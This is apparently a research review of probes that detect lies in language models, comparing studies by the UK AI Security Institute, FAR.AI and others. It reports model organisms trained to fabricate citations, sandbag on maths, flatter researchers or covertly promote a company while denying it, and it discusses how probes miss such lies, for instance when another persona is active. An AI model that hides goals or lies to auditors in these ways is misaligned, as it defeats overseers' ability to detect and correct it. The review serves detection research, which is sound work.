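| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model answers multiple-choice questions on biosecurity or cybersecurity in a harmful context. | A wrong answer to a question it gets right in neutral contexts |
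| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | A user asks whether the model knows how to do something hazardous. | Denying specific knowledge that it has |

Kretschmar and colleagues tested three probes. The first used the instruction pairs. The second took its reading after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with "No" already filled in as the model's reply. They trained the third on the benchmark itself, to see how well a probe could do with the right examples. Only the third detected the lies in the Knowledge Report dataset.

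So the activations contain something that separates these lies from the honest answers, but the other two probes don't detect it. It may not be a representation of lying. Some honest answers in this dataset admit knowledge, so their wording differs from that of denials. Others deny knowledge the model doesn't have, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the topic is familiar. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) avoids the difference in wording by testing probes only on answers that deny knowledge.

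Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. When the UK AI Security Institute checked the Harm-Pressure Choice data for *Did you lie?*, it found that perhaps a third of the underlying questions had a faulty answer key. A language model used as a checker disagreed with 34% of the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's supposed lies and 13% of those on its supposedly honest answers. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.77 on this dataset. The checker also makes mistakes, so the true maximum is uncertain, but a mediocre score on this dataset is weak evidence against a probe.

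Kretschmar and colleagues left Gemma out of both harm-pressure datasets because it produced fewer than 100 lies, and left Mistral and Qwen out of the Convincing Game because those models didn't describe themselves consistently. An average over the benchmark's datasets therefore mixes differences between kinds of lie with differences between models.

### Scores far below 0.5

Wrong labels and missing information push an AUROC towards 0.5. They can't easily explain an AUROC well below 0.5, such as the 0.374 on Gemma. Multiplying that probe's scores by −1 would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.374 = 0.626. An AUROC of 0.01 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round.

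*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that training labels can cause a truth probe to rank true and false answers backwards, even if the model has not learned to hide the truth from it. In the experiment, a model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user is either an ally, who should get the true value, or a rival, who should get the opposite. If the probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are the same in every example, so the labels don't determine which of them the probe learns. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that learned to follow the required answer will rank every case backwards.

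A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. In it, the first entry of an activation encodes the true value, and the second encodes the required answer more strongly.

| User and bit | Activation | Score, trained on allies only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally, 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival, 1 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival, 0 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

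With the usual penalty on the weights, a probe trained on the two ally activations has the direction (1, 3). It gives more weight to the second entry because that entry varies more. It misclassifies both rival activations, for an AUROC of 0. Training on all four activations gives the direction (1, 0), which classifies all of them correctly, so the rival activations did contain the true value even though the first probe got them wrong.

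Jayabahu found this pattern in a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The ally-only probes also scored 1.000 at some earlier layers, and their rankings reversed only in later ones, plausibly because the late layers are preparing the answer and so represent it more strongly.

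The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so part of the improvement could have come from the extra data. The prompt also stated the bit, so a probe could have read a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work the bit out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Mixed probes on a Gemma model told to deceive rivals then did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely. But that model lied to rivals only some of the time, so this version doesn't fully repeat the main result.

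A perfect score also does not mean that the model uses the probe's direction. Adding multiples of the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Retraining a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings and leaving its weights unchanged. When a new probe was trained for each wording, using only ally conversations, AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained once, on another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986, although both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. Someone using only the retrained probes might have concluded that changing the wording reversed the model's representation of truth.

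Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains low scores in other studies, but the older failure on sentences with "not" has the same structure. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. They separated the two by adding negated sentences to the training data.

The remedy requires labelled lies of the relevant kind, so it is of limited help to someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Users also need labelled lies like these to discover that a probe has reversed and needs its sign changed. Until they discover this, a reversed probe would lead them to investigate honest answers and trust lies.

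### One representation of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes transfer poorly because models represent different kinds of deception differently, so no single probe will detect them all. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

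They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on the ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest or deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on samples from three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated because it comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half, where it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The probe meant for that kind was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the standard probe in 12. So matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, but not reliably.

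The largest gain was on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. The standard probe scored 0.374 on this part, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. However, reversing the standard probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of the gain could come from correcting their direction. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has been told to protect the company. When the model admitted that Boeing had known about software problems, the standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion Jayabahu describes between the true answer and the required one.

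Some of Natarajan and colleagues' evidence suggests that the probes detect something in common. The scores of six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Many of the probes also did well on several of the new test sets. Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes may partly detect a general intention to deceive.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes more of the failure to narrow training data. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models that were told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On new questions of the same sort, AUROC was at least 0.998. When Kumar asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a formal academic, average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter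 model. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data brought AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger.

Most of the improvement on the larger model didn't come from the added styles. Kumar used layer 34 in the second experiment instead of layer 27, and at the new layer a probe trained without any added styles scored 0.921 on the four test styles, where the earlier probe had averaged 0.485. Adding the styles raised the score by another 0.062, to 0.983. On the smaller model, the score without added styles also rose, from about 0.78 in the first experiment to 0.916. The results support using varied training data, but they give at least as much reason to worry about the choice of layer.

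The probes may have detected something other than lies. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained a correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes scored these examples as highly as the lies. A perfect lie detector would have agreed with only 80% to 85% of the labels, assuming the models never lied under the honest instruction. The probes agreed with many more. Kumar concludes that they probably detect the deceptive instruction, or perhaps an intention that the model then fails to carry out. Training on more styles would make a probe better at recognising the instruction too.

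Kumar's other experiments support Natarajan and colleagues on transfer between kinds of deception. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on factual lies scored 0.147 on MASK, and the one trained on role-play scored 0.222. No probe trained on MASK scored above 0.53 on another dataset at any of the four model sizes. Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the test data made little difference on average. That result is hard to interpret because the baseline for the largest model is a mean transfer score of 0.602, while the six transfer scores that Kumar lists for that model average about 0.42.

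Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because probes restricted to one direction scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, because those probes used the direction in which the training activations vary most, which may have little to do with deception. Kumar's ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, and it scored 0.998 on the same data. The transfer failures are better evidence that no single direction works everywhere.

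A probe's failure on other datasets doesn't prove that the model represents different kinds of lie separately. All lies could share one direction, while each dataset also had its own correlate of lying that was easier to learn. Each probe would then rely partly on the correlate in its training data and do badly on the other datasets. Settling the question would take interventions to test whether the same edit changes the model's behaviour across different kinds of lie.

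Ying and colleagues, whose 2026 work several of these studies cite, take a middle position, arguing that some truth directions are general and others are specific to a subject or setting. On this view, a general probe is possible but may miss lies whose signal is mostly specific to one setting. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that in its tests, a probe trained on several settings together did about as well as the best probe trained on just one.

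### Restricting a probe to fewer directions

If probes fail because they rely on correlates of what they are meant to detect, giving them fewer directions to choose from may help. Two projects tried this with principal components. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction in which they vary most. The second is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to the first, and so on.

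In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo's role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other Apollo datasets. When the probes were not restricted to selected components, AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it reported on its trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging. They then used labelled examples from each test dataset to select helpful components one at a time, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-play. With 8 to 15 components, the probes performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the test dataset itself.

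This suggests that role-play activations contain directions that also work on other datasets, and that an ordinary probe trained on role-play gives too much weight to directions that don't. It doesn't show that all deception shares one representation, because the search chose different components for each dataset, and only five appeared in more than one selection.

A real monitor wouldn't have labelled examples from the test dataset, so Yoo and Skapars tried choosing components without them. They had a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the difference, and rate how likely that difference was to apply in other settings. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs.

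| Test dataset | All directions | Chosen from descriptions | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, and didn't test whether the model uses the chosen components. A description that helps choose a component could still be wrong about what the component represents.

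Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the layer 14 activations over each character's answers and took the first three principal components of these averages. They then trained probes using only an activation's position along those components.

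A probe of this kind has only four fitted numbers (three weights and a constant), so it has little room to fit the peculiarities of its training dataset. On five deception datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test data. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had done badly. Results got worse for some pairs that already worked well, and for some tests where the training and test data came from the same dataset. A repeat on Llama 3-8B gave broadly similar results.

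The method assumes that a model's state when it plays a spin doctor resembles its state when it deceives on its own initiative. Most of the test datasets also involved instructed lies or role-play, so they are a weak test of this assumption. One of the exceptions, Harm-Pressure Choice, has doubtful labels.

### Probes for harmful requests

Companies also use probes to detect requests for dangerous help, which people can usually label from the text alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that these probes transfer badly too.

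In one study, researchers trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to separate a dataset of harmful requests from one of harmless requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they flagged between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from other datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% when it was also tested on held-out examples from its training datasets, so a high score on such a test could come from vocabulary alone.

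To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions in different sentence patterns. The table gives the accuracy on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for probes trained on AdvBench and harmless instructions.

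| Model | Original test | Harmless version, same pattern | Harmless version, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probe on Llama flagged about 79% of the harmless requests when they followed the same pattern as harmful ones, but only 4% after rephrasing. Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

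These controls are convincing evidence that the probes relied heavily on surface patterns, but Wang and colleagues go too far when they call this inherent to probing. Changing the layer and the type of classifier didn't help much, but they trained each probe on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one. If sentence patterns alone separate the two datasets, a probe can tell them apart without learning anything about harm. When Wang and colleagues prompted three of the models to judge whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so they could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

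Another difficulty is that accuracy depends on the threshold. A probe can flag almost none of the requests in a dataset that contains only harmful ones and still rank them above most harmless requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a broader design, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and each test leaves one whole dataset out of the training data. David and Fomin (2026) report in *Prompted to Discriminate* that leaving out datasets in this way lowers AUROC by 0.08 to 0.16, a substantial loss but far from a collapse. The earlier study that found this drop looked for features that identify particular datasets and concluded that these features didn't cause the drop.

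David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, also tried to make probes transfer better. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the end of it. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the model's reply. On datasets left out of training, average AUROC rose by about 0.04 for Llama, 0.03 for Gemma and less than 0.01 for Qwen, whose probes were already close to perfect. On HarmBench, one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues' probes had failed on, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

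Telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what either letter meant, improved the ranking about as much. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on asking the model about harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

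## Tests on models whose hidden beliefs have been checked

In most of these transfer tests, the labels recorded what someone had told a model to do, which may not match what it believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and don't have them. They give a reason similar to Boxo's, which is that finding out what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection.

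A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to answer "green" as a reflex, with nothing inside it that marks the statement as false. The model's answer is the same in all three cases, but a good lie detector should flag only the first. If the detector doesn't flag the answer, researchers can't tell whether the detector failed or the model never lied. If the detector does flag the answer, it may have picked up some other trace of the training instead of a lie.

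The circularity also limits which lies a test can include. Researchers can include a lie only if they can show that the model believed otherwise, so the test leaves out lies that nobody knows how to expose. Smith and colleagues looked at several workarounds and judged them valuable but not sufficient alone.

### Two hopes for a lie detector

How much this matters depends on what people want from a detector. In *Did you lie?*, Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute distinguish a weak hope for detectors from a strong one.

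The weak hope is that a lie detector will be one useful tool among several for auditing a model. Moderate accuracy is enough for this, and it doesn't matter much if the detector responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, as long as it helps people find harmful conduct. Auditors need other tools anyway, because a model could pursue a bad goal without being aware of it and so honestly deny having it.

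The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about beliefs, such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control". A developer could base a safety argument on such a claim. A dangerous action may be a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model also held a dangerous goal would suggest that it will try again.

The strong hope requires a very accurate detector. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies having one, and the detector doesn't flag the denial. If the detector is equally accurate on lies and honest answers, the remaining chance of a hidden goal is 1 minus the balanced accuracy, so reducing it to 5% requires a balanced accuracy of 0.95. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models the institute tested, its best probe reached 0.91, and that was on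 lies the model was instructed to tell. Asking more questions helps only if the detector doesn't make the same mistake each time.

Even a perfect detector would cover only what a model asserts. A model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out.

### What earlier model organisms believed

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The institute surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The developers of one family, which underperforms on tests, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

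Other developers had tried to check their models' beliefs. The "Taboo" organisms give hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data. These hints don't prove that a model knows the word, because it could learn which hints to give without representing the word. The best evidence came from organisms that act on a belief about the user's gender while denying that they know it, but one trained to treat the user as a woman assumed that the user was a man on 23% of new questions.

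Many organisms are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable about its own behaviour. When the institute asked the ordinary model about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, the model claimed to have them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a model is wrong about itself this often, its false denials may be mistakes rather than lies.

### Thirteen organisms and four detectors

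The institute therefore built its own organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. There were seven hidden behaviours: fabricating citations about AI safety, underperforming on maths questions in English, promoting itself, steering users away from harming animals, flattering researchers from Anthropic, treating the user as a woman, and treating the user as a man. One of the fourteen combinations didn't lie consistently, which left thirteen. The training went as follows:

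1. The researchers wrote a system prompt that told the model to discuss the behaviour openly in its reasoning but deny it in its answers.
2. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions, some that called for the behaviour and some borderline cases. The researchers mixed in ordinary trivia.
3. Qwen answered the questions with the system prompt in place.
4. GPT-5.5 made small edits to keep the transcripts consistent.
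5. The researchers removed the system prompt and trained Qwen on the transcripts.

One of the resulting models was asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. It reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asked directly about their gender, the model reasoned that it knew the answer but replied that it had no information about it.

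To check that the models held the beliefs, the researchers kept only transcripts whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. But the models had learned from reasoning that contained sentences expressing it, so they might write similar sentences without believing them. The researchers also tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar questions where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it, such as translations and a maths problem disguised as an interview puzzle. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the questions. The labels for the other four behaviours are based only on the written reasoning.

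The institute tried four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answer, without the system prompt, and rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.
- The Apollo probe, which learns from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, read the tokens of the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe read the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" to the question "did you lie?".
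- A classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions.

The researchers trained the last three separately for each model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

The first test covered prompted lies by 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The questions were trivia that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and 64 other prompts gave it reasons to lie. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The labels are not fully certain, though, because a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief.

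On the trained organisms, results were much worse. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, and its AUROC was the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. Its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, which is close to chance, but much of that fall came from a threshold that didn't suit these conversations.

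To find out whether the training or the behaviour caused the drop, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the original gender prompts. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed again, with balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they don't work on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the extra training made it fail on the gender organisms.

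The chain-of-thought judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge read that reasoning. The test would have excluded a model that hid its belief from its written reasoning. The institute acknowledges this bias and concludes that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

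### A larger training set and a different result

In *Telling FIBS*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, report much better results for probes on organisms from the same set. They avoided the labelling problem during training by using "contextual falsehoods", which contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. If a search tool returns one figure and the assistant reports another, the transcript alone shows the statement is false, so the example can be used with any competent model. They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, whose labels depend on what the particular model believes.

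Their training set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In about three quarters of them, the assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and replies truthfully or falsely. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so a probe has to detect the combination of the reply and the first answer's honesty, since neither is enough alone. As with the swapped labels in the earlier toy data, a weighted sum can detect that combination only if the model has already computed it.

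FAR.AI tried four probe designs, each reading six layers. The first averaged linear probes trained on each layer, and the second did the same with small neural networks. The third used the average of the activations over several tokens and how they varied together. The fourth, the axial probe, was a small transformer with 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes. Their median AUROCs on the organisms were 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, in that order, so a transformer that nobody can interpret gained almost nothing over averaged linear probes.

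At test time, the researchers added a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and ran the probe once with "Yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "No":

contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

The contrast should be high after a lie, when "Yes" is another lie and "No" admits the first one, and low after an honest answer. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

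In one test, the researchers first established the model's belief from its behaviour. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key favoured a particular option. When the key contradicted its belief, the model sometimes argued for the key's option without mentioning the key. In a follow-up question, the researchers asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. On a question about the Palaeolithic, the axial probe's contrast was −14.81 for the answer that matched the model's belief and −0.48 for the one that didn't. The second score was higher than those of all 197 honest answers but still below zero, so zero would have been a poor threshold. On most of the larger models, both the axial probe and the model's own reply to the follow-up question ranked the answers almost perfectly.

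The organism test used the institute's seven behaviours on Qwen 3.6 27B and an eighth organism that secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about other organisms' goals, so the same statement, such as "I don't fabricate citations", could be a lie from one organism and true from another. They removed the written reasoning before using the probe. They compared the probe's contrast with a self-report score, the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" in reply to the same follow-up question.

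| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Protects animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Treats user as a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
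| Treats user as a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.908 | 0.913 | 40% | 39% |

The last two columns use a threshold that flags at most 2% of each organism's honest answers.

The self-report score uses only output probabilities, and its median is as good as the probe's, so the median result gives no evidence that access to the activations added anything. But the two detectors failed on different organisms, so using them together might help. On the organism that flatters researchers, the probe caught six times as many lies as self-report did, while self-report was much better on both gender organisms. Self-report would stop working if a model learned to keep lying when asked the follow-up question, and it isn't known whether the probe would still work after the same training.

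These results support the weak hope but not the strong one. With a detector that catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers, an unflagged denial lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 50% to about 38%.

The same study reports that its probes were slightly better at detecting sabotage by AI agents than text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. The AUROCs were 98.7% for the probes and 97.7% for the monitors on one benchmark, and 98.0% and 97.6% on another.

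### Why the two studies disagree

The headline figures make the gap look larger than it is, because the institute emphasised balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold while FAR.AI reported AUROC. FAR.AI also ran a closer comparison on the seven shared organisms, in which it left the written reasoning in the transcript and asked no follow-up question.

| AUROC | Four AuditBench behaviours | Two gender behaviours | Maths | Median |
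|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Axial probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Linear probes on one layer, trained by FAR.AI | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The institute adapted the first four behaviours from "AuditBench", a collection of organisms. FAR.AI took the institute's group averages from a chart. Those averages cover organisms built on both versions of Qwen, whereas FAR.AI used only one version.

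The median gap between the Did-You-Lie probe and the axial probe is 0.19. Architecture explains 0.09 of this gap if the axial probe is compared with a linear probe on the best layer, and all of it if the linear probe is on the worst layer. In the best-layer comparison, the rest could come from the training data, the questions, the honest examples or the position at which the probe reads. FAR.AI didn't separate the effects of these factors. It also used the test results to choose the best layer, which makes the single-layer probes look better than they would in practice.

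The written reasoning also complicates the comparison, because once an organism has written "I do know the user is female", the activations at later tokens can encode that sentence. The axial probe averaged 0.95 on the gender organisms in this comparison, but only 0.81 and 0.83 in the main test, which removed the reasoning. The main test also added a follow-up question, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

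FAR.AI's results show that the institute's low scores came partly from the probes it used, but not how either set of probes would perform on a model that became dishonest on its own. The institute trained its model organisms to imitate a model following a secret instruction, so their lies may be more like prompted lies than the lies of a model that developed its own reasons to lie.

### When another persona answers

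FAR.AI designed the Bird Labs organism so that one line of the system prompt determined whether it had a hidden goal. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 replies to questions about graphics processors when that line described the user as an enterprise customer, but never recommended the company when the line described the user as being on the free tier. It denied having a hidden goal in both settings.

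The probe caught 94% of these denials with enterprise users but only 2% with free-tier users, and its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.75. FAR.AI suggests that a different persona was answering free-tier users and that it, in a sense, believed it had no hidden goal.

Whether the probe failed here depends on the definition of a lie. The institute counts a denial as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that conversation, so the free-tier denials would be honest and the probe would be right not to flag them. Liars' Bench counts a denial as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, so by that definition the probe would have missed these lies. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the wider problem of how descriptions such as "deceptive" relate to descriptions of a model's mechanisms. If a model has several personas, it may be unclear which persona's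 belief a probe should detect.

Under either definition, an auditor who tested this organism only with free-tier prompts would find nothing, even though it steers nearly every enterprise customer who asks about graphics processors. FAR.AI therefore warns that a probe may miss a dangerous persona that isn't active during the audit.

### A failed probe or a wrong label

The probe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.63, was on the organism that underperforms at maths. FAR.AI argues that the probe may be working correctly and that the model may not believe, when someone asks, that it has the hidden goal. It gives three pieces of evidence:

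- This organism tends to reason "I am trained to do X", while others reason "I do X" or "I know X".
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism.
- When the researchers first had the organism answer a maths question, so that its own behaviour was visible earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

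The first point is speculative, as FAR.AI says. The second is weaker than it looks, because the oracle (AUROC 0.80) and self-report (0.72) both found information in the model that the probe missed.

The third result has two possible explanations. The example may have given the model a belief it lacked, or it may have turned the denial into a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe had learned to detect, because a capable model can recognize that the earlier answer is wrong. In the second case, the probe would improve even if the model already had the belief. Adding an example improved the AUROC on all eight organisms, including those on which the probe already performed well.

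The institute's evidence suggests the opposite. On 94% of unfamiliar questions, its maths organisms reasoned about underperforming, a higher rate than the gender organisms reached on their own test. FAR.AI also kept only denials whose written reasoning showed the goal, so these denials are lies by the institute's standard. FAR.AI could reply that the model thinks about its habit while doing maths but only recites a trained sentence when asked about it.

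Comparing detectors that use different evidence is one test that could help to tell a failed probe from a wrong label. If a label is wrong, the detectors should all do badly on the same answers. On the gender organisms, self-report scored 0.96 and 0.97 where the probe scored 0.83 and 0.81, so the model carried the relevant information and the probe missed part of it. The result for the maths organism is less clear, because no detector in that comparison did well.

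A second test would be to run the ordinary Qwen model, which has no hidden goal, over the conversation that contains the wrong maths answer. If the probe's scores rose just as much on that model's activations, the visible mistake would explain the improvement.

Researchers could also use the maths organism's training to vary its incentive to lie. Its system prompt told it to admit the behaviour to users who asked about it in Spanish, so researchers could ask the same unfamiliar questions in English and Spanish. Accurate admissions in Spanish would suggest that the model can access the belief when asked, although a trained confession can be as reflexive as a trained denial. It would be stronger evidence if editing the activations that seem to carry the belief changed both the model's maths answers and what it says about them.

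Researchers also need to settle the labels before they see the probe's scores. If they question labels only when a probe does badly, the probe will seem more accurate whether or not it works. FAR.AI kept the 0.63 in its main results, so its reinterpretation didn't inflate the figures.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Another way to test a detector is to remove any difference in wording between lies and honest answers. In the Knowledge Report part of Liars' Bench, 125 of the 139 lies from Llama 3.3 70B deny knowledge, while most honest answers admit it. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that checking whether the reply denies knowledge separates the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

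They therefore selected the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer," which on Llama gave 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They tested persona directions like those of Mahadik and Skapars, which run from the average activation for honest characters to the average for deceptive ones. They also made a direction from new characters, some of whom denied things they knew. On the full dataset, this direction detected denials whether they were true or false, flagging 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer.

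The researchers then built a "knowledge direction" that used no examples of lies written by the model:

1. Take 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 that nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details about real places.
2. Write the same denial into the model's reply after every question, once in each of two phrasings, and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the known ones.

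A high score along this direction should mean that the model knows the answer, so a reply that denies knowing it is a lie. The method detects lies by measuring what the model knows and comparing that with its reply.

To judge the scores, the researchers drew 1,000 random directions and computed an AUROC for each on the same replies. On Llama, a direction had to score above 0.733 to beat 97.5% of the random ones. Random directions can score far from 0.5 because the lies and honest denials answer different questions, and differences in topic can separate the two groups along many directions.

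| Model | Level to beat | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
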